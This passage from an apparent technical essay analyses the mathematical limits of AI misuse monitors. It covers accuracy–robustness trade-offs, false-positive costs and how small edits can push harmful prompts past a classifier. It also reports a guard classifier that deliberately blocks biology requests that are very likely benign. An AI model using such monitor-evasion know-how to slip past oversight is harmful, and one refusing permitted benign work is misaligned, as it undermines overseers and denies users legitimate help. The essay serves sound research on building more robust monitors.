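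None of this carries over to text, where harmful and harmless inputs can be very close. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones, and 200 unsafe counterparts made by changing as little as possible. One pair contrasts killing a Python process (stopping a computer program) with killing a person. By the edit distance in *CERT-ED*, counted in whole words, "kill a Python process" and "kill a person" are two edits apart. If a monitor classifies both correctly, their margins add up to at most one, so it can be robust to every one-word edit on at most one of them.

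Röttger and colleagues chose these pairs to be close, so the pairs don't show how often similar ones occur in ordinary traffic. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a guard model, comes closer to showing this. Its developers paired harmful prompts in every subcategory with benign ones from plausible educational, journalistic, defensive or clinical settings, rather than making minimal edits, so that each benign example would be something a real user might type. These pairs may differ by many words, but they show that honest users write about the same subjects as malicious ones.

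Researchers can also measure distance between embeddings, the lists of numbers that language models use to represent words. The answer then depends on the embedding. *Assessing Robustness of Text Classification through Maximal Safe Radius Computation* (2020) compares several, including some adjusted with information about synonyms and antonyms. An embedding could place "2 hours" far from "20 hours" and "chikcen" close to "chicken", which would let the classifier's score change gradually with distance in the embedding. But the embedding itself would then change sharply with a small edit such as adding a zero, and the 2/d bound would still apply to the whole system, from typed characters to final score.

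Embeddings and other internal features don't always separate the classes well, either. *What Intermediate Layers Know* (2026) tries to detect harmful prompts from changes in entropy, a measure of uncertainty, inside Llama-3.1-8B. Harmful prompts were easy to distinguish from routine requests, but harder to distinguish from harmless prompts that touched on crime or drugs. The paper attributes this to the model processing these borderline prompts much like harmful ones. The comparison used 100 prompts per class and one family of features, so other features might better separate harmful prompts from borderline ones.

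### Lost detail and hidden intent

Gottschling and colleagues don't apply their theorem to safety monitors. The following comparison is an inference from the definitions, not a published result.

A solver has to restore detail that the scanner has nearly erased, so a faint trace of that detail in the data has to produce a large difference in the output. A monitor instead reduces a long text to one number, and most differences between texts, such as the name of the dish or the order of the sentences, should hardly affect that number. It needs to change sharply only where a small change to the text turns something harmless into something harmful. The argument is therefore much weaker for monitors than for solvers, at least when the text itself determines whether it is harmful.

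The text of a request often doesn't show whether the user means harm. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of a request to find vulnerabilities in "my code". A programmer may want to repair the code, while somebody else may want to break into a system that runs it. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) warns that queries useful to biologists and security professionals could be dangerous when malicious users send them.

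In inverse-problem terms, the user's intent lies in the kernel, because two people with different aims can type the same words. The monitor then receives the same input from both and must give both the same score, so it will be wrong about one of them however steep the function is. If one in 1,000 people who type a certain request means harm, passing it is wrong 0.1% of the time and flagging it is wrong 99.9% of the time. The lowest error rate any classifier can achieve, here 0.1%, is called the Bayes error. No amount of training will produce a monitor that gets all 1,000 right, though the operator may still prefer to flag the request if the possible harm is great enough.

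Even a perfectly stable monitor makes this error. Instability becomes a problem when the wording contains a faint clue to the user's intent. Suppose malicious users phrase a request slightly differently from professionals. A monitor that relies on this difference has to react strongly to small changes in wording, just as an accurate solver has to amplify faint traces in its measurements. The monitor will then flag an honest user who happens to use the telltale phrase, and it can miss a malicious user who leaves the phrase out, by accident or on purpose.

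*How Does Bayes Error Limit Probabilistic Robust Accuracy* (2024) describes how requiring a classifier to give nearby inputs the same prediction can add to the unavoidable error already caused by ambiguous labels. If a cluster of nearby texts contains 90 harmless and 10 harmful ones, a monitor that gives them all the same verdict gets at least 10 wrong, even if a careful reader could classify every text correctly.

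*Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026) measures a related gap between the prompt and the outcome, using 41,944 answers from seven models to about 6,000 prompts. The prompt's label (harmful or not) matched the answer's label in only 50.46% of cases, or 62.8% in a sample of 1,050 that people checked. The mismatches include clearly malicious prompts that the model refused, so they don't measure the share of prompts with hidden intent. Of the prompts that drew a harmful answer from at least one model, only 3.5% did so from all seven. These results show that a monitor which reads only the prompt can't tell whether the model will produce anything harmful. The paper proposes reading the start of the answer, which supplies much of the missing information.

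The model's answer doesn't show what the user plans to do with it, so companies collect information about the user. OpenAI's programme checks identity and trust, and now offers eligible users fewer refusals for authorised defensive work. Anthropic's Mythos 5 is the same underlying model as Fable 5, with some safeguards lifted for vetted organisations. These checks work like the second reading on the two-pixel scanner, which distinguished images that the first could not. They are noisy, since a trusted user can still turn malicious and an honest one may fail to qualify.

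### Paying with false positives

A monitor that flags everything has a perfect detection rate and perfect stability, so these two goals conflict only if false positives matter. Béthune and colleagues show mathematically that shifting all of a classifier's scores far enough in one direction gives it 100% recall on one class and 0% on the other.

The conflict involves the detection rate, stability and the false-positive rate. To see how they trade off, suppose, with made-up numbers, that harmless items' scores are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and harmful items' scores have mean 4 and the same distribution otherwise. A threshold of 2.33 flags 1% of harmless items and 95% of harmful ones. Now suppose that small changes can lower any harmful item's score by 1. The mean harmful score then falls to 3, and the monitor catches only 75% of harmful items at the same threshold.

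Lowering the threshold to 1.33 restores the robust detection rate to 95% but raises the false-positive rate to 9%. The three thresholds below have these effects for a service that receives a million items, 100 of them harmful.

| Threshold | Detection rate | Robust detection rate | False-positive rate | False alarms per million items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.33 | 95% | 75% | 1% | about 10,000 |
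| 1.83 | 98% | 88% | 3% | about 34,000 |
| 1.33 | 99.6% | 95% | 9% | about 92,000 |

Going from the first row to the last catches about 20 more of the 100 harmful items if all of them carry the worst change, but also adds about 82,000 false alarms. When harmful items are this rare, even a small rise in the false-positive rate overwhelms reviewers with false alarms.

A better monitor could avoid that trade-off. If the harmful items had a mean of 5 instead of 4, the original threshold would flag 95% of them after the push, with false positives still at 1%. With the original distributions, limiting the push to 0.5 would raise the robust detection rate from 75% to 88%. Halving all scores would not help, because it would also halve the push, the spread and the gap between the means. Training for stability helps only if it reduces the push by more than it reduces the gap.

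The trade is explicit in Kumar and colleagues' defence, which runs a filter on a prompt and on shortened versions of it, and flags the prompt if the filter flags any of them. If someone has added words to a harmful prompt, up to a set limit, one of the shortened versions is the original. The defence therefore detects such altered prompts at least as often as the filter detects the originals. On unaltered harmful prompts, a filter based on Llama 2 detected 92% of 520, and a smaller, specially trained filter detected all 120 it was tested on.

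More checks mean more chances of a false alarm. With up to 20 tokens added at the end, the Llama 2 filter wrongly flagged about 3% of safe prompts and the trained filter about 2%. When the additions could come anywhere in the prompt, there were more versions to check, and the Llama 2 filter's accuracy on safe prompts fell faster. The trained filter stayed accurate, perhaps because its training data included shortened safe prompts. With up to six tokens scattered through the prompt, it still labelled 99.2% of safe prompts correctly, but each prompt took 28 seconds to check.

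These seemingly acceptable false-positive rates come from ordinary safe prompts that ChatGPT generated. False positives are harder to avoid when a safe prompt closely resembles a harmful one. For example, one of the safe prompts in *XSTest* asks how to kill someone in Call of Duty, a video game. Without the last four words, it becomes a question about killing someone, which a good filter should flag. If the filter does flag it, the guarantee forces the system to flag the question about the game too. A better filter cannot prevent this, because the harmless prompt is an allowed alteration of the harmful one.

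Anthropic made a similar tradeoff in Fable 5, whose classifier has a deliberate "safety margin" of biology requests that are very likely benign but are still blocked. This puts the boundary on the harmless side, as an uneven division of the distance d would. The company says it is being cautious about requests with both good and bad uses, and that missing a dangerous one could be catastrophic. At launch, it reported that its safeguards across all subjects triggered in under 5% of sessions. The effect on users was uneven, since most people never ask about biology and those who did had almost every question diverted.

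## Proofs for and against a conflict in classifiers

Yang and colleagues' formula shows that a classifier can be both accurate and stable when harmful and harmless inputs lie far enough apart. Often the two classes overlap, so no classifier gets everything right. Some theorems show that a classifier must then give up a great deal of accuracy to withstand small changes, while others show that it need give up almost none. The theorems differ mainly in how large the changes are compared with the differences between the classes.

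### One reliable clue and many weak ones

Tsipras and colleagues constructed a population in which every highly accurate classifier is fragile. The items are split equally between two classes, such as harmful and harmless. Each item has one reliable feature, equal to +1 or −1, which indicates the correct class with probability p. It also has k weak features, each a random number with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of +η for harmful items or −η for harmless ones, where η is small.

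With k = 10,000 and η = 0.03, a single weak feature points to the right class only about 51% of the time. The average of all 10,000 is right 99.9% of the time, because averaging cancels most of the randomness. If p is 95%, a classifier trained for accuracy will therefore rely on the weak features.

Now suppose that a perturbation may shift every feature by up to 2η, which is 0.06 here. It can turn a mean of +0.03 into −0.03, so that a harmful item's weak features look exactly like a harmless item's. The reliable feature hardly moves. Tsipras and colleagues prove that under such perturbations, any classifier with an accuracy of at least 1 − δ has a robust accuracy of at most

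δp / (1 − p).

For p = 0.95 this is 19δ, so a classifier with 99% accuracy has at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% accuracy has at most 76%.

Counting items shows where the 19 comes from. Among 1,000 harmless items, 50 have a reliable feature that wrongly points to harmful, while their weak features point to harmless. If the classifier mislabels only 10 of the 1,000, it calls at most 10 of those 50 harmful, or one in five. Next, take 1,000 harmful items and shift their weak features. In 950 of them, the reliable feature now points to harmful and the weak ones to harmless, just as in the 50. The classifier gives them the same treatment, so it flags at most one in five, or 190. (The other 50 now look like typical harmless items, and flagging those would use up the permitted errors much faster.)

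The theorem applies to every possible classifier, no matter how much data it was trained on, but the conflict concerns only the last few points of accuracy. A classifier that uses only the reliable feature scores 95% with or without the perturbation. Tsipras and colleagues show that the training method determines which kind of classifier results. For a standard linear method, ordinary training gives accuracy above 99% and robust accuracy below 1%, while training on worst-case perturbations gives 95% for both.

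A misuse monitor may well use weak clues such as vocabulary, tone and formatting alongside a reliable one, the content of the request. The theorem matters only if the reliable clue is sometimes wrong. If that clue is right with probability p = 99%, the theorem limits a 99% accurate classifier to 99% robust accuracy, which adds no constraint. The text of a recipe determines whether it is dangerous, so a filter that reads it perfectly has p = 1 and faces no such conflict. When harm depends on the user's hidden intent, p stays below 1. The theorem then becomes relevant if weak clues such as tone and vocabulary help predict intent and a user can change all of them without changing the request.

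### Errors and fragile successes

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split a classifier's robust error into two parts:

robust error = ordinary error + boundary error.

The boundary error is the share of items that the classifier labels correctly but that an allowed change can push across its decision boundary. The recipe filter flagged 95 of 100 dangerous sentences, but it missed 30 of those 95 after somebody altered them. On the 100 sentences, its ordinary error is 5%, its boundary error is 30%, and its robust error is 35%. Robust error is by definition the sum of the other two, for any monitor and any perturbation set.

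Reducing one of the two parts can increase the other, as Zhang and colleagues show with an example. Inputs are numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the true label alternates between intervals as wide as the largest allowed perturbation. A classifier that matches the true labels makes no ordinary errors, but a perturbation can move any input into a neighboring interval, so its robust error is 100%. A classifier that gives every input the same label is wrong half the time with or without perturbations, so its robust error is 50%, which is the lowest possible.

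Real classes rarely alternate so sharply. *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks* (Zhang, Peng and Yang, 2026) analyses populations in which the probability that an input is harmful changes gradually and may dip below one half in a small region. A classifier can label this region harmless, or label it harmful like its surroundings. Labelling it harmless adds about r, the size of the perturbation, to the error, because a perturbation can change the classifier's decision on inputs within r of the region's edges. Labelling it harmful adds about h^(β+1), where h is the region's width and β measures how smoothly the probability varies.

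For β = 1, the classifier should therefore erase any island for which h² is less than r. If r is 0.01, it should erase islands narrower than about 0.1, constants aside, which includes islands almost ten times as wide as the perturbation. Some of this loss remains even for a classifier with full knowledge of the population. Zhang, Peng and Yang also prove that, for some sizes of perturbation, a method whose ordinary error falls as fast as possible with more data cannot also have robust error that falls as fast as possible.

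"Kill a Python process" resembles such an island, a harmless request surrounded by threatening ones, and a monitor trained to minimise robust error might wrongly flag it. The resemblance is loose because the theorem assumes that inputs fill a continuous space fairly evenly, while real requests cluster around common topics and leave most possible strings of characters unused.

### When harmful items are rare

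Harmful requests usually make up a small share of a monitor's traffic. In *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification*, Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues (2020) prove that unequal class sizes alone can create a conflict. In their model, each class forms a bell-shaped cloud with the same spread in every direction. The clouds' centres are 2m apart, and a perturbation can move an item a straight-line distance of up to ε, where ε is less than m.

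The worst perturbation moves each item directly towards the other cloud. Minimising robust error is therefore the same as minimising ordinary error for two clouds whose centres are each ε closer to the midpoint. If the classes are equally large, the best boundary runs through the midpoint in both cases, so the same classifier minimises both errors. If one class has a share π below one half, the most accurate boundary lies q/(2m) from the midpoint towards the rarer class, where q = ln((1 − π)/π). The most robust boundary lies further in the same direction, at q/(2(m − ε)).

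The made-up monitor from the discussion of false positives, with mean scores of 0 for harmless items and 4 for harmful ones and a standard deviation of 1, shows how large the difference can be. Suppose that one item in 100 is harmful and that changes can move any score by up to 1 in either direction. Dobriban and colleagues' formulas then give these thresholds:

| | Lowest ordinary error | Lowest robust error |
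|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 3.15 | 4.30 |
| Detection rate | 80% | 38% |
| Robust detection rate | 44% | 10% |
| False-positive rate | 0.08% | 0.001% |
| False-positive rate after the worst change | 1.6% | 0.05% |
| Total robust error | 2.1% | 0.95% |

The classifier with the lowest robust error misses 90% of altered harmful items. Its robust error is barely below the 1% that would result from flagging nothing. This happens because robust error weights misses and false alarms equally, and harmless items outnumber harmful ones by 99 to 1. Minimising it therefore mainly protects harmless items from changes that would get them flagged.

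Few operators of a misuse monitor would want that. If they consider one miss as bad as 99 false alarms, the two classes carry equal weight again, both thresholds move to 2, and the conflict disappears. It also disappears if they fix the false-positive rate on unaltered items. Dobriban and colleagues' proof implies that among all classifiers with a given false-positive rate, a threshold on the same score gives both the highest detection rate and the highest robust detection rate. So in this model, the rarity of harmful items doesn't force a choice between sensitivity and robustness.

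The result depends on measuring perturbations by straight-line distance. If each feature can instead change by a fixed amount, as in Tsipras and colleagues' example, the best robust linear classifier ignores the weak features and the conflict returns. The result also assumes that inputs form two round clouds of equal spread, which real inputs don't. A third class can also create a conflict. Dobriban and colleagues give an example with classes of 35%, 30% and 35% along a line, in which a classifier that never uses the middle label has a lower robust error than the most accurate one.

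### Boundaries that barely move

*On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Geometric Accuracy in Adversarial Training* (Morris, Murray and Stinson, 2026) compares the most accurate classifier with the one that has the lowest robust error against changes of size ε. Both classifiers can be as complicated as necessary. Within any bounded region, their decision boundaries are at most a constant times √ε apart. If the most accurate classifier's boundary is smooth, this limit shrinks to a constant times ε.

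The proof bounds the distance D that the optimal robust classifier's harmful region can extend into an area where harmless inputs are more common. Cutting a ball out of this extension removes false alarms in proportion to D. It also creates new boundary, where perturbations cause errors in proportion to ε divided by the ball's radius. Because the classifier is optimal, the reduction in false alarms can't exceed the increase in these errors. Near a corner, the ball can be only about as large as D, so D² is at most of the order of ε. Along a smooth boundary, the ball can have a fixed radius, so D itself is at most of the order of ε.

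A boundary that stays in place can still have many items close to it. In the two-cloud example with equal classes, the optimal threshold is 2 with or without perturbations, yet the detection rate is 98% and the robust detection rate is 84%. Morris and colleagues' theorem bounds how far the boundary moves, but it doesn't limit this 14-point drop.

Their assumptions suggest that ordinary accuracy falls only a little. Near the most accurate boundary, harmful and harmless inputs are almost equally common, so moving the boundary slightly removes about as many errors as it adds. The increase in ordinary error grows with the square of the distance moved, so for a smooth boundary it is on the order of ε².

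The size of the perturbation seems to explain why this result differs from that of Tsipras and colleagues, whose accurate classifiers lose nearly all their robustness. Morris and colleagues fix the population and consider what happens as ε shrinks, while Tsipras and colleagues require ε to be at least 2η, the whole distance between the two classes' means on each weak feature. Morris and colleagues describe the earlier result as one about linear classifiers, but Tsipras and colleagues' theorem covers any classifier, so linearity doesn't explain the difference.

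In the example with 10,000 weak features and η = 0.03, the classifier that averages them is 99.9% accurate without perturbations. It is still 99.7% accurate when each feature can shift by 0.003. Its robust accuracy falls to 50% for shifts of 0.03 and to 0.1% for shifts of 0.06. The conflict therefore disappears for small perturbations, as one would expect from Morris and colleagues' result. (Their theorem doesn't strictly cover this population, because it requires smoothly varying densities and the reliable feature takes only two values.)

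A text monitor doesn't meet that requirement either. Text changes in whole characters, and changing "2 hours" to "20 hours" can take a sentence from clearly safe to clearly dangerous with no gradual transition. The theorem also becomes weaker as the number of input dimensions increases, because for smooth boundaries the constant typically grows in proportion to that number. For an input with thousands of dimensions, the bound is informative only when ε is tiny.

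### How many examples robustness takes

Morris and colleagues also prove a version for classifiers that learn from a finite sample. For a smooth boundary in d dimensions (d is no longer a distance here), they need slightly more than 1/ε^(2d) examples, which is about 10²⁰ when ε = 0.1 and there are only ten dimensions. The sample has to be this large because the examples must be dense enough to locate every part of a boundary that could have almost any shape.

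Learning takes far fewer examples if the developer settles for the best classifier in a limited family. A family's VC dimension is the largest number of inputs that its members can label in every possible way. In *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates*, Hanneke and Shaeiri (2026) prove that for a family with VC dimension D, roughly D/t² examples are enough to get within t of the family's lowest robust error. This leaves out a constant factor and a term for the chance of an unlucky sample. For D = 1,000 and t = 0.05, the bound is about 400,000 examples times the constant. Ordinary learning needs the same order of examples in the worst case.

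Their method draws random subsets of the training data, finds the classifier in the family with the fewest robust errors on each subset, and combines these classifiers by vote. The vote matters because Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro showed in 2019 that for some families and perturbation sets, no method that must return a single member of the family can learn to be robust, even when the VC dimension is 1.

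This theorem suits text monitors better than the geometric theorems do, because the inputs can be anything and the perturbation set can include paraphrases. But the developer has to know the whole set and find the classifier that makes the fewest errors over all of it, and nobody can list every paraphrase of a sentence. The exact method also uses every subset of the training data, and 100 examples have about 10³⁰ subsets. The guarantee is also relative, so if every classifier in the family has a high robust error, the vote may too.

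### Stable networks that training misses

In *The Mathematics of Adversarial Attacks in AI*, Bastounis, Hansen and Vlačić (2021) describe classification problems for which a stable and accurate neural network exists. If the network's size is fixed in advance, however, no network of that size is both stable and accurate once there is enough data.

The true label in their construction depends only on an input's first coordinate, and alternates in stripes that get narrower towards zero. The second coordinate is zero for inputs with one label and a tiny positive number for inputs with the other. A network can therefore classify every example correctly from the second coordinate alone. But a tiny change to that coordinate then flips the network's output without changing the true label. A network that classified inputs by their stripe would avoid this, but a network with a fixed number of neurons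 can switch its output only a limited number of times along a line. With enough data, the examples occupy more stripes than such a network can separate.

This holds for every network of the given size, so no training method can get around it, including training on perturbed examples. The proof requires a network built from ReLU units, a common kind that outputs zero for negative inputs and passes positive ones through unchanged. It also requires a sample larger than a constant times

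((N₁ + 1)(N₂ + 1) ⋯)^(3/2),

where N₁, N₂ and so on are the numbers of neurons in the hidden layers. Making more examples unstable requires a still larger sample.

Without its constant, the formula gives about 1,000 examples for one hidden layer of 100 neurons, about a billion for three such layers, and 10⁴⁵ for ten layers of 1,000 neurons. A small probe might meet this condition, but no large guard model will. Developers can also choose a bigger network when they have more data, and Bastounis and colleagues prove that a large enough network can be stable and accurate.

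Even that network is guaranteed to withstand only extremely small changes. The guaranteed size shrinks with the fourth power of the number of examples, so for 1,000 examples it is around 10⁻¹², again leaving out a constant. The assumption about labels is the least realistic, because there is no evidence that harmful and harmless requests alternate in endlessly narrowing stripes. A monitor may still learn a fragile clue that happens to match the labels in its training data.

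### How many parameters stable fitting takes

A more general theorem relates stability to a network's size. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, consider a model with p parameters (p was a probability in Tsipras and colleagues' example) that fits n training examples in d dimensions. If it fits them closely enough, its Lipschitz constant must be at least of the order of

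√(nd/p).

MNIST has n = 60,000 training images of handwritten digits, each with d = 784 pixels. A model that fits them with 60,000 parameters, one per image, has a Lipschitz constant of at least about 28, ignoring constant factors. Lowering this bound to 1 takes nd parameters, or about 47 million. Fitting the data smoothly can therefore require d times as many parameters as fitting it at all.

The proof starts with a single function with Lipschitz constant L. In high dimensions, the outputs of a smooth function cluster tightly around their average, so the function can hardly be near +1 on half the examples and near −1 on the rest. The chance that it fits n random labels is at most about e^(−nd/L²). A model with p parameters can represent roughly e^p noticeably different functions. For one of them to have a fair chance of fitting the labels, p must be at least nd/L², which rearranges to the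 bound.

The theorem assumes that the inputs have this clustering property, which is called isoperimetry. Nobody has established whether text has it. The theorem also assumes that the labels are partly random, and that the model fits them more closely than it could without memorising some of the noise. A monitor's labels are noisy, because people often disagree about whether a text is harmful. But a developer can stop training before the monitor starts to memorise the noise, and then the theorem doesn't apply.

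Bubeck and Sellke made a tentative comparison with real image networks, using estimates of how many dimensions the images effectively vary in. For MNIST, they predicted that robust networks need between 1 million and 10 million parameters. In other researchers' experiments, robust accuracy rose sharply at around 200,000 parameters and was still rising at 3 million. For ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, they predicted 10 to 100 billion parameters, well above the size of the networks that researchers were then training for robustness. They also proved that compressing a large network into a small one hardly helps, which matters for developers who want a small monitor that takes little compute to run.

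A classifier's Lipschitz constant depends on the arbitrary scale of its scores, so *The Price of Robustness* (von Berg, Fono and colleagues, 2026) replaces it with class stability, the average distance from an input to the nearest input that gets a different verdict. The paper proves that if p is at least n and d is large, a classifier that fits its noisy training labels too well has a class stability of at most on the order of √(p/(nd)). With as many parameters as examples, the average distance is at most about 1/√d. Again, a classifier needs about nd parameters to keep this distance from shrinking as d grows.

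Von Berg and colleagues trained fully connected networks of different widths until they fitted at least 99% of their training images. Wider networks had a larger average distance to the boundary, but the increase levelled off at the largest sizes. The trend agrees with the theorem, though on small colour photographs these networks classified only about half the test images correctly.

Data with more extreme values can weaken the requirement. Peter (2026) proves in *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates* that the original bound still holds under a milder form of clustering as long as the model isn't too large for its dataset. For much larger models, the bound can fall to about n√d/p, and he constructs data for which it does. A stable fit may then need only n√d parameters instead of nd, or 1.7 million instead of 47 million for the MNIST figures.

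Large guard models may already have enough parameters to satisfy the nd rule. A model with 8 billion parameters and 100,000 training examples does so if its inputs effectively vary in no more than 80,000 dimensions. Meeting the rule would remove one obstacle to stability, but it wouldn't alone make the monitor stable. Peter cites work by Bombari and colleagues (2023) on a simple type of network that remains fragile at every size.

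The classifier version also averages over all inputs. If one item in 10,000 is harmful, harmful items contribute almost nothing to the average, so a monitor could have a large class stability even if a single typo could get any harmful item past it.

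## Estimates of how strongly learned functions react to small changes

Bubeck and Sellke's theorem sets a minimum steepness for models of a given size that fit noisy data closely, but a trained model can be far steeper, so finding a particular model's steepness requires measurement. The Lipschitz constant is an awkward measure because rescaling the scores changes it, so numerical analysts often use a relative measure, the condition number. Researchers have extended the condition number from matrices, such as the two-pixel scanner's, to learned functions in two ways.

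### Two condition numbers

Savostianova, Ceruti and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Low-Rank Training via Approximate Orthonormal Constraints*, compare relative changes. They take the relative change in the output, divide it by the relative change in the input that caused it, and look for the largest such ratio among very small changes. For a smooth function f, this gives

‖J(x)‖ · ‖x‖ / ‖f(x)‖,

where J(x) is the matrix of f's derivatives at the input x. A value of 5 means that a 1% change in the input can change the output by about 5%.

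Lezeau and Lotz (2026), in *Tubular Neighbourhoods of Pfaffian Sets and Applications to Neural Networks*, consider only the verdict, not the size of the scores. Their condition number is ‖x‖ divided by the distance from the input x to the decision boundary, so a value of 5 means that a change one fifth as large as x can reach the boundary.

Suppose a monitor reads two features of an item, a and b, computes 3a + 4b, and flags the item if the total is at least 40. An item with a = 6 and b = 8 has a size of √(6² + 8²) = 10 and gets a total of 50. The total changes by at most √(3² + 4²) = 5 per unit of change in the item. Since the total is 10 above the threshold, the smallest change that brings it down to the threshold has size 10/5 = 2. The distance-based condition number is the item's size divided by the size of this change, or 10/2 = 5.

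The derivative-based number depends on what counts as the output. If the output is the excess over the threshold, the number is 5 × 10/10 = 5, as before. If it is the total, the number is 5 × 10/50 = 1. If the monitor turns the excess into a probability with a sigmoid, the usual S-shaped function, the item scores 0.99995, where the curve is almost flat, so the number drops to about 0.002. The same change of size 2 brings the item to the threshold in all three cases, so a small derivative-based number doesn't show that a verdict is safe. Multiplying all the scores by 10 changes neither number, which is their main advantage over the Lipschitz constant.

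The distance-based condition number grows without limit as an input approaches the monitor's decision boundary. Any monitor that takes continuous inputs, flagging some and passing others, has inputs arbitrarily close to that boundary, so its worst-case condition number is infinite. It is more useful to measure how many inputs have a large condition number.

### Upper and lower estimates

Nobody can compute a large network's Lipschitz constant exactly. Each ReLU unit is either on or off for a given input, and the network is linear across inputs that produce the same pattern of on and off units. The constant is the steepest slope among the patterns that inputs can produce, but 100 units allow up to 2¹⁰⁰ patterns, or about 10³⁰. *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks* (2018) proves that the problem is NP-hard even for networks with two layers. If P ≠ NP, as most computer scientists believe,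 no method solves every case in a reasonable time.

The simplest estimate multiplies the constants of the layers. This estimate is never too low, because each layer can stretch a change by at most its own constant, but it can be far too high, because the direction that one layer stretches most may be one that the next layer shrinks. Suppose the first layer multiplies one feature by 10 and another by 0.1, and the second layer does the reverse. Together they leave every input unchanged, so the true constant is 1, but the estimate is 100. With ten such pairs in a row, the true constant is still 1 but the estimate is 10²⁰.

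*Fitting Is Not Enough* (2026), a paper on heavily compressed language models, calls the product "significantly loose". In *Lipschitz constant estimation of Neural Networks via sparse polynomial optimization*, Latorre, Rolland and Cevher (2020) get a tighter estimate by treating the whole network as one optimisation problem. Their estimates improved on existing alternatives for one way of measuring distance, but they tested small networks, some with random weights and others trained on handwritten digits.

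Some of the looseness comes from using too large a constant for a single layer. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026), a survey of the field, proves that the sigmoid has a constant of 1/4, where earlier work had used 1. For a network with ten sigmoid layers, this correction alone lowers the product of the layers' constants by a factor of 4¹⁰, about a million. *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz* (Nair, 2025) halves the usual constant for softmax, the function that turns a language model's scores into probabilities, and proves that no smaller constant is possible.

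To get a lower estimate, researchers compute the slope at many sample inputs, or search for a small change with a large effect, and keep the largest ratio of output change to input change they find. The true constant is at least that large, but it may be larger because the function could be steeper at inputs they didn't test. *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks* (2023) therefore computes both upper and lower estimates. A function is proven stable if its upper estimate is low, or steep if its lower estimate is high. If the upper estimate is 10²⁰ and the lower one is 3, the function could still be stable or steep.

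Savostianova and colleagues prove a similar product bound for condition numbers. They found that shrinking a network by giving its layers fewer independent directions can greatly increase the layers' condition numbers. They saw this in a small digit classifier after removing 80% of the parameters from four layers. They then trained such networks while holding each layer's singular values within a narrow band, which keeps its condition number small. These networks matched or exceeded the full-sized originals in both accuracy and robust accuracy. This suggests that some of the steepness in small models is avoidable, which matters for monitors because developers often want them to be small and cheap to run.

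### Measurements on image classifiers

Maheshwari, Malaya and colleagues (2023), in *An Estimator for the Sensitivity to Perturbations of Deep Neural Networks*, measured derivative-style condition numbers for two older image classifiers, AlexNet and VGG-19, on 16,500 photographs. For each photograph, they searched for a tiny change that altered the label, then compared the relative change in the scores with the relative change in the photograph. The condition numbers ranged from 12 to 651 for AlexNet, with an average of 102, and from 16 to 825 for VGG-19, with an average of 117. Random changes of the same size gave averages of less than 2 and about 3, respectively. On average, the search found sensitivities roughly 40 or 50 times higher than random testing did, and the true worst case may be higher still because the search gives only a lower estimate.

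Their search also gives a rough estimate of the distance-based condition number. The changes that altered the label averaged about a thousandth of the photograph's size, which corresponds to a condition number of around 1,000, ten times the derivative-based average. The smallest change was about 10⁻⁸ of the photograph's size, too small for an ordinary image file to store. That photograph must already have been almost on the boundary, so its label was easy to change mainly because of its position, even if the slope there was gentle.

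Beerens and Higham (2023), in *Adversarial Ink*, tested how well the condition number, which is computed from derivatives, predicts fragility. Their network had 100 hidden units and recognised handwritten digits with 97% accuracy. For each of 1,000 correctly classified digits, they computed the condition number and searched for the smallest change that altered the network's label. Digits with higher condition numbers tended to need smaller changes, but the correlation was only −0.52, so a straight line through the data accounts for about a quarter of the variation.

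In a second test, each pixel could change only in proportion to its own brightness, so the black background stayed black. The correlation then weakened to about −0.33 for one search method and −0.34 for another. Beerens and Higham suggest this was because the changes were larger, which makes derivatives at the original image a poorer guide. Judging from the two-feature monitor, another reason may be that their formula divides by the overall size of the ten scores, while the label changes when the gap between the top two closes.

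Lezeau and Lotz prove that if inputs are spread evenly over a ball, or follow a bell-shaped distribution around a point, the share with a distance-based condition number above t is at most a constant divided by t. They measure an input's size from the centre of the ball or distribution. An input with a condition number above t lies within a certain distance of the boundary, and doubling t halves that distance. Because the boundary is a surface, the layer around it becomes about half as thick and holds about half as many inputs.

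The theorem covers networks built from Pfaffian functions, which are smooth functions, such as the sigmoid, whose derivatives are polynomials in the functions themselves. This excludes ReLU. The theorem also requires that the surfaces where two scores tie have no singular points. For a network with h hidden units, the constant includes the factor 2^(h(h−1)/2). Beerens and Higham's network has 100 units, so this factor is about 10¹⁴⁹⁰ and the bound gives no information for any condition number that could matter.

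For a single layer of w sigmoid units with rational weights and n inputs, Lezeau and Lotz replace that factor with wⁿ. With 100 units, wⁿ is 10,000 for two inputs and 10¹⁵⁶⁸ for the 784 pixels of a handwritten digit image. The theorem shows how the share of fragile inputs shrinks as t grows, but it can't yet certify a network of practical size.

Lezeau and Lotz note that a stable label can be wrong. For example, a monitor that flags nothing has no decision boundary, so by their convention all its inputs have a condition number of zero, the best possible value.

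### Transformers

Most guard models are transformers, the kind of network behind modern language models. A transformer represents a text as a list of vectors, one for each token (a word or part of a word). Its self-attention layers replace each vector with a weighted average computed from all of them, and the weights depend on dot products between the vectors. *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih, 2020) proves that this operation has no global Lipschitz constant.

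For example, suppose each token is a single number, and the tokens are 0, −10 and 10. Multiplying the first token by each of the three tokens gives 0, so all three get equal weight and the first output is 0. If the first token rises slightly above 0, weight moves from −10 to 10, and the output rises about 67 times as fast as the token. With −100 and 100 in place of −10 and 10, it rises about 6,667 times as fast. The slope grows with the square of the tokens' size and has no upper limit. Kim and colleagues propose L2 self-attention, a version of self-attention that does have a Lipschitz constant.

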